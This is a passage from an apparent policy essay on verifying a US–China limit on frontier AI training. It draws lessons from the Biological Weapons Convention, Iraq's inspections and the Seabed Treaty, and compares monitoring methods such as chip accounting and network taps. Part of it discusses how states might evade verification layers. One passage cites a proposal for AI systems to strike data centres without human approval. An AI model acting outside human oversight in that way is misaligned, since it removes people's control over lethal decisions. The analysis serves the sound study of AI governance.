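Governments have signed many arms agreements while knowing far less about each other than data-centre records would reveal, and the results have varied widely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale. Iraq faced inspectors for much of the period from 1991 to 2003 and never convinced the United States that it had stopped making forbidden weapons. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 had very light checks, and no violation is known.

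### Why the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It created no inspectorate, but a party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

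American officials accepted this partly because they doubted the weapons were useful. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, summarised the government's reasoning in the spring of 1971 in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Inspections could work only if they were extraordinarily intrusive, for Americans as well as Soviets, and the weapons had "questionable utility". All agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, the head of the US agency told the Senate in 1974 that the weapons' military usefulness was "dubious at best" and concluded that being able to verify the ban was "less important".

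Neither side proposed inspectors because inspections would have been intrusive. The United States was willing to sign without inspections because the weapons had little value. States did insist on verification for the chemical weapons ban, even though inspecting chemical plants is also intrusive.

Both governments also had other reasons to agree quickly, none of which required inspectors. The United States had already given up biological weapons, so it had nothing more to give up under a treaty that bound everyone else, as both Kissinger and Iklé pointed out. The Vietnam War had also intensified public criticism of the US biological weapons programme, and the Nixon administration wanted to answer it, according to Wampler (2001) in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, a guide to the declassified documents. A White House memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian suggests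 that the Soviet Union accepted a separate biological ban partly because it expected Washington to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

Accounts differ on whether the superpowers gave up inspections in negotiations. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that they deleted on-site verification from an earlier British draft, but Kissinger wrote in his memorandum that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for it. His account is probably more reliable because he was writing while both drafts were under consideration.

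### A banned programme that grew

The Soviet Union had already decided to expand its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg, summarising a long history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, dates the decision to the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places it between 1969 and 1971.

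The new programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only. At least seven plants were kept ready to produce biological weapons if a major war seemed near, and together they could have made thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them.

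Outsiders learned about the programme mainly through an accident and a defection. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and caused a major outbreak, which gave other countries reason to suspect a violation, as UNIDIR (2000), the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts. During the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* openly accused Moscow of breaking the convention. But the details came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the signing. (Leitenberg gives the month as October and Zilinskas as March.)

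The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the United States and Britain discovered it. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in their posts. Leitenberg describes Yeltsin as "unconcerned and essentially oblivious". A leader who takes no interest in a weapon may also fail to stop the people who make it. The same could happen under a frontier limit if a head of government who thought AGI was a fantasy never asked what the army's laboratories were training.

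### Did the Americans project their own doubts?

There is better evidence that American officials found biological weapons useless than that they assumed Soviet officials agreed. UNIDIR says that the convention reflected Nixon's view that the weapons had very limited military value. Iklé reasoned, in effect, that a ban "does not deny us" anything useful, and concluded that verification mattered less. That conclusion follows only if the weapons were also useless to the Soviet Union, or would do the United States little harm in Soviet hands. Neither Iklé nor Kissinger estimated how much Soviet leaders wanted them.

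The weapons were worth more to the Soviet Union partly because it expected different wars. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe, NATO forces there and China. Zilinskas adds that the Soviet Union had a 4,300-kilometre border with China, where it feared a war against very large numbers of troops and where nuclear weapons might have been a poor response. An American general could therefore have been right about the weapons' value in American wars and still have misjudged their value to Moscow.

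A few years earlier, however, many Soviet generals might have shared the American view. According to Zilinskas, the programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, and one of its scientists later said that the military command had considered ending it. Most senior defence officials believed that nuclear weapons had made biological ones far less important. (A 1967 decree calling for new chemical and biological preparations fits this account less well.) So the American officials may have been wrong mainly because their picture of Soviet interest was out of date by the signing.

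Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. The quickest way to get it was to tell the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The evidence for this story is patchy. The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret, the quotation may be apocryphal, and Pasechnik, who described a crucial memorandum by Ovchinnikov, had only heard about it from friends.

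If the story is right, it is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. A laboratory that wanted more chips could likewise promise better cyber weapons to a government with no interest in AGI.

American officials also had reason to suspect that biological weapons might become more useful. Some non-aligned countries argued that the weapons were not a significant military threat, and *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a set of talking points for a scientific expert, proposed citing recent advances in molecular genetics in reply. The United States thus treated the weapons as a serious future danger when it argued for the ban but as having dubious value when it explained why the ban needed no inspectors, and Iklé did both within a few paragraphs of his testimony.

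Signing the convention may still have been reasonable. Without it, the Soviet Union would probably have expanded its programme anyway, and Washington and London would have had no treaty to invoke in 1990. Iklé also warned the Senate not to treat the convention's limited verifiability as a precedent for other arms agreements "where these special conditions would not obtain". They would not obtain for a state that believes in AGI and accepts a frontier limit, because it would be giving up something it thought enormously valuable and would expect great harm if its partner cheated.

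### Which side was the doubter?

The United States had the clearest doubts of any party to the Biological Weapons Convention about the weapons' usefulness, and it gave them up before the treaty existed, without inspection. This is evidence for light checks on a doubting state, although the convention is often cited as a warning against trusting a partner that seems to have no motive to cheat. The Soviet Union, which did cheat, had come to believe in the weapons, and the United States had not insisted on inspecting it. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a doubting state sees too little danger in its rival's project to pay for monitoring.

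Even the United States, which had lost interest in biological weapons, did not fully comply with its own ban. Wampler reports that the CIA violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. The stock could have sickened or killed millions of people. A Senate investigation exposed it in 1975. Nixon's sincere loss of interest had not been enough to control every agency, and a country with a legislature less willing to investigate might never have found out.

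The Biological Weapons Convention is better evidence of what states may want to do than of what they could hide under an AI agreement. A biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, so a covert AI project on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme would probably be easier to notice, at least while frontier training still takes thousands of chips.

Moscow never seemed convinced that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit had been superficial. Soviet scientists later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had assured them the American programme continued. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme,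 some of them after Nixon's announcement.

It is unclear how much difference the false reports made. *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) says that, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, the reports may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might have cheated more because of the reports. Inspections of the United States could have removed an excuse for the Soviet programme, but probably not Ovchinnikov's reason for promoting it.

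### Iraq could not prove that it had stopped

Iraq was under much greater pressure to prove that it had stopped. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to make sure it did. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion of 2003, which found that Iraq had no such weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Yet Iraq had continued to obstruct inspectors.

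Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections to protect his regime. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and in captured recordings officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime.

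A competing explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. The choice of sites favours Coe and Vaynman's explanation, because a government that was only bluffing Iran would have had as much reason to turn inspectors away from factories as from palaces. But that choice would not have reassured anyone at the time, since a government that still had weapons might also have hidden them in palaces and left the Special Security Office to guard them.

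Iraq's past made its position worse. It had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until the defection of Saddam's son-in-law led to their discovery. American intelligence agencies therefore expected to find little direct evidence even if the programmes continued. In 2002 they concluded, based almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons.

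Iraq could gain little from an absence of evidence. Suppose an analyst is initially 80% sure that a secret programme exists and thinks a skilled concealer would have a 90% chance of leaving nothing to find. Finding nothing should lower the analyst's confidence only to 78%. If inspections would find a real programme nine times out of ten, finding nothing would lower it to 29%. An honest state with a record of concealment therefore has the most to gain from thorough inspections, as long as it can survive them.

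Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no secret programme, which some scholars doubt. They reason that inspectors could have watched every plausible site, and that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost. But that group worked in an occupied country whose former ruler could no longer refuse access. Its success shows that enough access can settle whether a country has a secret programme, but is little evidence of whether a government in power would grant that access.

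Iraq, too, still wanted the weapons while its programmes were inactive, and it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. A state that had trained no large models for five years might similarly be waiting for sanctions to end or for chips to become available.

The closest parallel for a frontier limit is a government that runs domestic surveillance or military planning in the same data centres that inspectors want to see. Such a government might turn them away even if it had no interest in AGI. It could move the secret work elsewhere, but the believing state would then want to inspect the new site. Admitting inspectors would usually be less dangerous than it was for Saddam, because few governments negotiating a frontier limit would face a partner openly trying to overthrow them. Chinese officials might still worry that inspectors would steal trade secrets or identify targets for a cyberattack.

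### A treaty that held

The Seabed Treaty forbids parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. It provides for no routine inspections, but each party may observe what the others do there. If it becomes suspicious, it can consult them, ask for help in arranging an inspection or go to the Security Council.

The most likely reason the treaty succeeded is that hardly anyone wanted what it banned. By 1971 both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines, which can move and are hard to find. The treaty did not restrict those submarines. A launcher fixed to the seabed would have been difficult to maintain and vulnerable once an enemy had located it. Even US government agencies disagreed over whether the treaty was worth having, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

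Compliance can't confirm this explanation, because the seabed would be empty whether states gave up a weapon they wanted or never wanted it. Evidence from before the treaty could show which was true. If archives showed that a navy had designed and budgeted for seabed launchers, then cancelled them because of the treaty, we could conclude that the treaty restrained it, but if they held only a few studies that admirals had already rejected, the treaty probably changed little.

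The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which the great powers wanted. While the treaties lasted, these powers spent less on large warships, though they continued to arm in other ways. Coe and Vaynman write that spies could not detect a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but that the British Admiralty thought a large one would be easy to spot. The treaties suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s without inspectors, so light checks can work for a weapon that states value if other states can see it from outside.

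A frontier limit set far above anything either side planned to build might resemble the Seabed Treaty, and light checks would then be enough for the time being. Such a limit could still be useful. Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that agreements made when relations are fairly good can forestall an arms race if relations later worsen. But the limit's early success would not be evidence that light checks could enforce a lower limit that stopped a laboratory from training the model it had planned for next year.

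### How much three cases can prove

These three cases could have been picked to suit the argument, and the Soviet violation is unusual. CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes it as the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating an arms control treaty made after the Second World War. Comparing it with the Seabed Treaty doesn't show how often lightly checked agreements fail.

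A few cases can refute a general rule. The Soviet programme shows that one party's low opinion of a weapon does not guarantee the other's restraint, and Iraq shows that a state may obstruct inspectors without having a secret weapons programme. Estimating how often such cases occur would take a much larger sample.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* lists about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. A researcher could sample from them at random before looking up which ones had held. The sample would also need negotiations that failed, such as the interwar talks on armies and air forces, in which Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its weakness. Leaving these out would hide the risk that demanding thorough checks might prevent any agreement.

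Counting violations would be harder, because light checks also make violations less likely to come to light. In this invented example, thorough checks halve the number of violations but appear to make matters worse:

| | Light checks | Thorough checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 100 | 100 |
| Agreements violated | 20 | 10 |
| Chance that a violation comes to light | 25% | 90% |
| Known violations | 5 | 9 |

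The researcher would therefore need to know how thoroughly historians had been able to look for cheating. Archives opened after a government fell would be especially useful, whether or not anyone had accused that government of cheating.

The size of a violation also matters. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and broke the SALT II nuclear arms agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Neither agreement collapsed as a result. Recording these cases simply as "violated", alongside the biological weapons programme, would equate a single radar with an entire banned industry.

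Vaynman argues that states choose how to monitor an agreement based on whether they expect each other to cheat and how sure they are. Rivals who expect cheating usually sign nothing, but when political upheaval makes them less sure, they may risk an agreement with intrusive monitoring. States that confidently expect cooperation can rely on informal restraint without monitoring, and when upheaval makes them less sure, they tend to sign formal agreements with only simple exchanges of information. Thorough checks would then be more common where the risk of cheating was already higher. A fair comparison of thorough and light monitoring would therefore match agreements whose parties were about equally suspicious of each other when they signed.

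Testing whether a state that doubts a weapon's value needs less checking would also require knowing how much each party had wanted the forbidden weapon. Inferring this from whether the party later cheated would be circular, so the evidence would have to come from budgets, war plans and internal memoranda written before the signing. The United States has released many such papers on biological weapons, but the Soviet papers on the decision to expand its biological weapons programme are still classified. Even in this best-known case, a researcher could document only how much one side valued the weapons.

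## What happens if the doubting state changes its mind

Even complete records of what a government wanted when it signed would soon go out of date. In the simple example, a covert project costs 10 and detection brings a penalty of 40, so a state with a valuation of 10 complies without any checks. If its valuation rises to 100, deterring it requires a detection probability of 0.64. With a 10% chance of such a change each year, the chance of one within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

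By the earlier calculation, a believing state could do without serious monitoring only if it was at least 98% sure that its partner was a true doubter. If a doubter has a 10% chance of changing its mind each year, a believing state that was certain on signing day could be no more than 98% sure about ten weeks later. It could stay at least 98% sure for five years only if that yearly chance were 0.4% or less.

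The 10% is invented, and nobody knows the real rate. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China agrees to a deal partly because falling behind looks more frightening as AI grows more powerful. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique, is less sure that Chinese leaders will change their minds. It estimates the American lead in models at perhaps eight months, and adds that Beijing might not see such a lead as decisive even if it were.

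Changes of mind may not come at a steady rate, either. A new leader or a single spectacular demonstration of AI capabilities could change a government's view within a month. A limit on frontier training would make such demonstrations rarer, because nobody could openly train the models needed for them. A doubting state might therefore keep its doubts longer inside an agreement than outside it.

### Why a late response may fail

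The believing state could start with light checks and tighten them once its partner came to value AGI more, but it might not find out in time. A government that decides it wants AGI has good reason to hide that decision, and public signs such as the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion may reflect a debate rather than a decision. The American officials who accepted a biological weapons ban without inspectors were probably relying on outdated beliefs about Soviet interest in those weapons.

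A government may also have done part of the work before it changes its mind, as insurance against being wrong about AGI. If this cuts the remaining cost of a covert project from 10 to 2, even a state with a valuation of 10 is slightly tempted to cheat, and deterring it takes a 16% chance of detection. If its valuation then rises to 100, deterrence takes a 70% chance, compared with 64% without the earlier work, and the project will finish sooner.

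Monitoring takes time to build. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, authorities would register the largest chip clusters first: those of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100 and 16 by the second year. At the speed the drafters assume, 1,000 chips need about 12 days to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, 100 need about 117 days and 16 need two years. The schedule is just fast enough to register clusters before they can reach the limit, but only if registration starts before the training does. A believing state that began counting chips a year after its partner changed its mind could be too late for any cluster of 100 or more, although a run on 100 chips would only just break the limit.

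Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power. A doubting state that changed its mind could therefore build the sites that monitoring would have to find if it started late.

The breakout time can also shrink during an agreement. Under *Plan A*, the United States and China pause software progress around 2030 but keep adding computing power. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if the deal collapsed. Total computing power would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that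 would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also immediately start using training methods that companies had published but regulators had banned.

On those numbers, a change of mind in the tenth year would be far more dangerous than one in the first. The draft treaty also lets chip production continue, but its ban on research into better algorithms and chips should slow this rise in danger.

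### Would a frightened convert cheat?

A state that comes to believe in AGI may gain new reasons to comply, because it may now fear an unrestrained rival and so lose more if the agreement collapses. If L rises from 40 to 200 while V rises from 10 to 100, the required detection probability is 0.30, compared with 0.64 if L had stayed at 40. The light checks in the earlier examples provide only 0.17, and L would have to rise to well over 400 for them to deter the state.

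Fear of losing control of an AGI reduces V instead of raising L, because that danger exists whether or not anyone finds the project. Suppose a government values a controllable AGI at 100 and thinks losing control would do it 600 worth of harm. A 10% chance of losing control reduces its valuation to 30 and the required detection probability to 0.29. At 13%, the project is no longer worth its cost.

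In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie put ambition and fear into one condition. They set the value of the agreement at 1 for each state, and the value of either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A state complies if

G × (1 − q) × f < 1

G is the value of winning the race, q is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and f is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Fast detection lowers f towards 0.5, because the other side can respond before the defector builds a lead.

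In Aarne and Petrie's example, where G = 1.5 and q = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as f, the first defector's chance of winning, is below 0.74. If the doubting state changed its mind and its G doubled to 3 while q stayed the same, it would defect even if its rival noticed at once. With immediate detection, it would stay in the agreement only if its estimate of the danger, q, rose above 33%. If poor monitoring gave the first defector a 90% chance of winning, q would have to rise above 63%.

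The condition probably makes fear look more effective than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would usually rather lose to a rival than suffer a global catastrophe, and that a state with a big enough lead could give up part of it to be careful.

In July 2026, readers argued about fear and cheating in comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A*. One commenter wanted the two powers to dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips. The commenter was not very worried about covert projects, arguing that governments willing to go that far would be too afraid of AI to attempt one. The commenter also gave spies a better than 70% chance of uncovering a project, and expected other powers to bomb it.

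Another commenter replied that in two-player models, each country can always gain power over the other by building an AI somewhat stronger than is best for both. If they think AI is very dangerous, the commenter argued, they will agree on a lower cap but still break it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when it isn't strictly in their interest. The other said this was a different reason from fear of AI, which only determines where the cap should be, and that whether the cap holds depends on honour and transparency.

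The reply is right about small violations but wrong about "always". Suppose each step past the cap gives a state 10 units of power over its rival, while the harm it expects from the added danger, in the same units, equals the square of the number of steps. The best violation is then five steps, for a net gain of 25. If the state expects ten times as much harm from AI, the best violation is half a step, for a net gain of 2.5. The state still gains from a small violation, but it would not start a covert project that costs 10 to gain 2.5.

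A government's incentive to cheat depends on how steeply it expects the danger to rise. A government that thinks disaster lies just past the cap has almost nothing to gain from cheating, but one that thinks AI is dangerous in general and a single further step would be fairly safe still has a motive.

Katzke and Futerman consider the steeper kind of danger. Their model also has two players, and they call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because a state in the model does not want to cheat on a compliant rival. But a government can come to believe in AGI without believing that a race would ruin everyone.

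Someone else in the July discussion imagined that both governments had an efficient method for building superintelligence and could use it undetected. Each would then have to hold back on its own, and would need to fear superintelligence much more to do that than to keep a deal that both can check. Aarne and Petrie's condition gives the same result, with a threshold of 63% instead of 33%.

Scher and colleagues call the incentive to defect illusory, because everyone would lose a race to superintelligence, but they still consider short-notice inspections critical. They also want force available as a last resort against governments that wrongly expect to benefit from recklessly built superintelligence. A doubting state that has just become interested in AGI might be such a government.

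Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that two countries that both fear uncontrolled AI still compete for power. They have to decide who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military sites and who gets the gains afterwards. A state that doubted AGI when it signed may have given up its claims for little in return, and may want them back once it changes its mind.

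### Leaving openly or cheating in secret

A state that regrets signing can ask for better terms, withdraw, or stay in and cheat. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), a think tank's warning against formal AI agreements, gives historical examples of withdrawal and cheating. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships without regard to the limits, while its former partners had spent years planning their navies around them. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. The R Street Institute blames both failures on weak verification and how little a state lost by defecting. But better verification would not have stopped Japan, because it left publicly.

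A state that cheats still benefits from its rival's restraint, while a state that leaves can use all its chips openly. Suppose the convert, with its valuation of 100, would gain 30 by leaving, after allowing for its rival's return to the race. With a penalty of 40, cheating is worth 90 − 140p, where p is the detection probability. The convert therefore cheats if p is below 0.43 and leaves if it is higher. If the treaty's exit terms are strict enough to make leaving worth less than zero, the convert cheats if p is below 0.64 and complies if it is higher. Strict exit terms therefore keep a state compliant only if monitoring is strong. At a detection probability of 0.5, they would lead the convert to cheat secretly when it would otherwise have left openly.

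Under the draft treaty, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal effective, as North Korea showed when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres.

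Chips that enforce the rules themselves would also make a sudden exit harder. Aarne and Petrie compare two uses of a tamper-resistant security processor attached to each AI chip:

- The chips only report what they are doing. A departing state can switch all of them to forbidden training at once, but so can its rival.
- The chips refuse forbidden work. A state cannot simply walk out, but if it secretly finds a way around the restriction, its rival remains bound and needs time to catch up.

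They think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because it makes a large lead harder to build. That conclusion depends on quick detection. They would favour chips that refuse if a defector could win within hours.

### Installing, triggering and reviewing

An agreement can prepare for a change of mind by requiring strong monitoring from the start, tightening monitoring when agreed triggers occur, or reviewing it on fixed dates.

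The deal in *Plan A* has to be "trustless" from the beginning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the scenario. It should work even if each side expects the other to try as hard as it can to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones, so nobody would need to ask whether China still doubted AGI. But a state that sincerely doubted AGI would bear the full burden of inspections from the first day, and might refuse to sign.

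Triggers would spare it that burden until something suspicious happened. They have to be events outsiders can see, such as a jump in chip purchases or a data centre's sudden switch from serving customers to training. Leaders' statements would make poor triggers, because governments would learn to keep quiet. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council can require additional monitoring once it finds a violation, which is too late to catch a state that has changed its mind but has not yet broken a rule.

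Someone must also be able to order an inspection. Any party to the draft treaty can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours after the Council calls for one. But the Council must decide by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country block an inspection of its own territory.

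The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a similar gap in *Plan A*. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on an AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem but American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The critic argues that a treaty should supply a procedure for such disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that muddling through would still improve on the present, and invited better proposals. A treaty that specified both the trigger and its consequence would at least settle in advance how far to tighten the checks, though governments could still argue over whether the trigger had occurred.

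Scheduled reviews take place whether or not anyone suspects that a partner has changed its mind. The draft treaty calls for a conference every three years. If a partner has a 10% chance of changing its mind each year, there is a 27% chance that it will do so between one conference and the next. Amendments need the Council's consensus, so a government that had just become interested in AGI could refuse to admit more inspectors. The treaty could prevent this by raising the level of checking by default at each review, unless both sides agreed to keep it low.

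How quickly the checks tighten depends mostly on whether the monitoring equipment is already in place. In this invented example, the believing state needs a year to notice a trigger. Strong monitoring takes two years to build, or three months to switch on if the equipment is already installed. Reviews take place every three years, so on average a change of mind happens 18 months before the next review.

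| Provision | Delay if equipment is in place | Delay if it must be built |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitoring from the start | None | Does not apply |
| Agreed trigger | 15 months | 3 years |
| Review every three years | 21 months on average | 3.5 years on average |

If a covert project takes two years, a trigger gives the believing state time to respond only if the equipment is ready. A review might also give it time, but if the doubting state changed its mind just after a review conference, the change would go unanswered for 39 months. A sensible compromise with a doubter would therefore be to install strong equipment at the start, run it at low intensity, and use both triggers and reviews to raise the intensity.

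The verification design has to allow checks to be tightened later. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules can only become more permissive, because nobody can force owners to install an update they dislike. That would suit an agreement that starts strict and relaxes. In an agreement that starts lenient, a doubting state that changed its mind would decline the update that tightened its checks. Permissions that expire unless both sides renew them would solve this, but would also let each side threaten to cripple the other's chips by refusing to renew.

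### When the believing state stops believing

The believing state can change its mind too, and the effect depends on which belief it loses. If it stops expecting AGI to bring power, its valuation might fall from 1,000 to 20, which would lower the detection probability needed to deter it from 0.95 to 0.17. If it stops thinking AGI is dangerous but still wants the power, it becomes more tempted to cheat. Under Aarne and Petrie's condition with G = 2, if the perceived chance of catastrophe falls from 33% to 5%, the highest safe value of f falls from 0.75 to 0.53. The agreement then holds only if detection is almost immediate. A doubting partner that never saw much reason to monitor its rival could easily miss the change.

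A successful limit might itself cause this loss of fear. After ten years without a disaster, voters could conclude that the danger was exaggerated, when in fact the limit had worked.

A former believer that has lost all interest in AGI poses little threat itself, but it may stop paying for monitoring. If its chance of catching a covert project drops from 0.64 to 0.17, a partner that values AGI at 100 can expect to gain from cheating. In the worst case, the two states switch roles, and the doubter comes to want AGI just as the state that was supposed to monitor it loses interest.

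Enforcement depends even more than monitoring on both governments staying convinced of the danger. Under *Plan A*, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and expect to lose its own in return. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, because the economic losses would be certain and enormous, and the violator might already have copied its models elsewhere. Both governments would need to remain strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was unacceptably dangerous, but presidents change and public support for a pause may fade.

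Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. The threat would then survive a change of mind. But the proposal would be hard to reconcile with the understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent announced in November 2026, under which no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

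## How much monitoring is needed, and what it costs

If strong monitoring had almost no drawbacks, the believing state could monitor every partner as if that partner were desperate to cheat, without having to guess what it thinks of AGI. The case for lighter checks therefore depends on how expensive heavy ones are, how many secrets they expose and how likely they are to make the partner refuse to sign. It also depends on what the checks can find, because inspections that would miss a covert project are not worth insisting on.

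### What each kind of monitoring can find

Monitors of a frontier limit have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and to find chips that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem this way and describes six "layers" of verification. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The report draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, and concludes that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. It treats satellite images as a useful supplement.

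| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and satellites | Where large data centres are, and sometimes what their owners are doing | In use now, with uncertain results against a state that hides its work |
| Chip accounting | How many chips a country has and who owns them | Practical for new chips, incomplete for those already sold |
| Devices in data centres | Whether known chips do only the declared work | Prototypes |
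| Inspections and interviews | Whether a site matches its description | Familiar from other arms agreements |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, whatever its size | Could start soon, but depends on someone coming forward |

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes how a tap could check a data centre without reading its secrets. The operator first declares what code, data and models its chips will run. The tap copies the traffic on a cable, reduces each message to a short mathematical fingerprint, and signs and dates it. The monitoring state keeps the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the messages. Later, the monitoring state checks whether the declared work is consistent with the fingerprints, and can challenge the operator to reproduce particular messages. According to the working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute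 verification*, such evidence could identify every pass of data through a model, which hardware performed it, and when.

Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large data centre whose owner is trying to defeat it. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. In the summer of 2026 the tests were still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing. At the Lucid site, a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds these devices and has an interest in their success, but it reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing automated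 AI development.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment in the *Plan A* scenario would be ready in one to two years. Harack and colleagues expect such devices to take a few years, though they think existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. The most recent assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors and was published by the Safe AI Forum in late November. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which complement one another. Shih, Song and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. They also call for research on verification that both sides can trust, which matters because neither government would install a device that only the other had examined.

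For an agreement signed in 2027, the believing state could rely on spies, satellites, chip records, inspectors and whistleblowers. Inspectors may see things their hosts want to keep secret, and the devices that might protect those secrets aren't ready.

Combining the six layers could greatly improve detection. If each had a 40% chance of catching a covert project and failed independently of the others, one layer would be more than enough to deter the state with a valuation of 20 in the earlier example. Two layers would have a 64% chance, roughly enough to deter a state with a valuation of 100, and all six would have a 95% chance, enough for a valuation of 1,000. But the 40% is invented, and the layers might not fail independently. For example, a security service strict enough to keep engineers from talking to inspectors would probably also keep them from talking to foreign spies.

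### How large a hidden project could be

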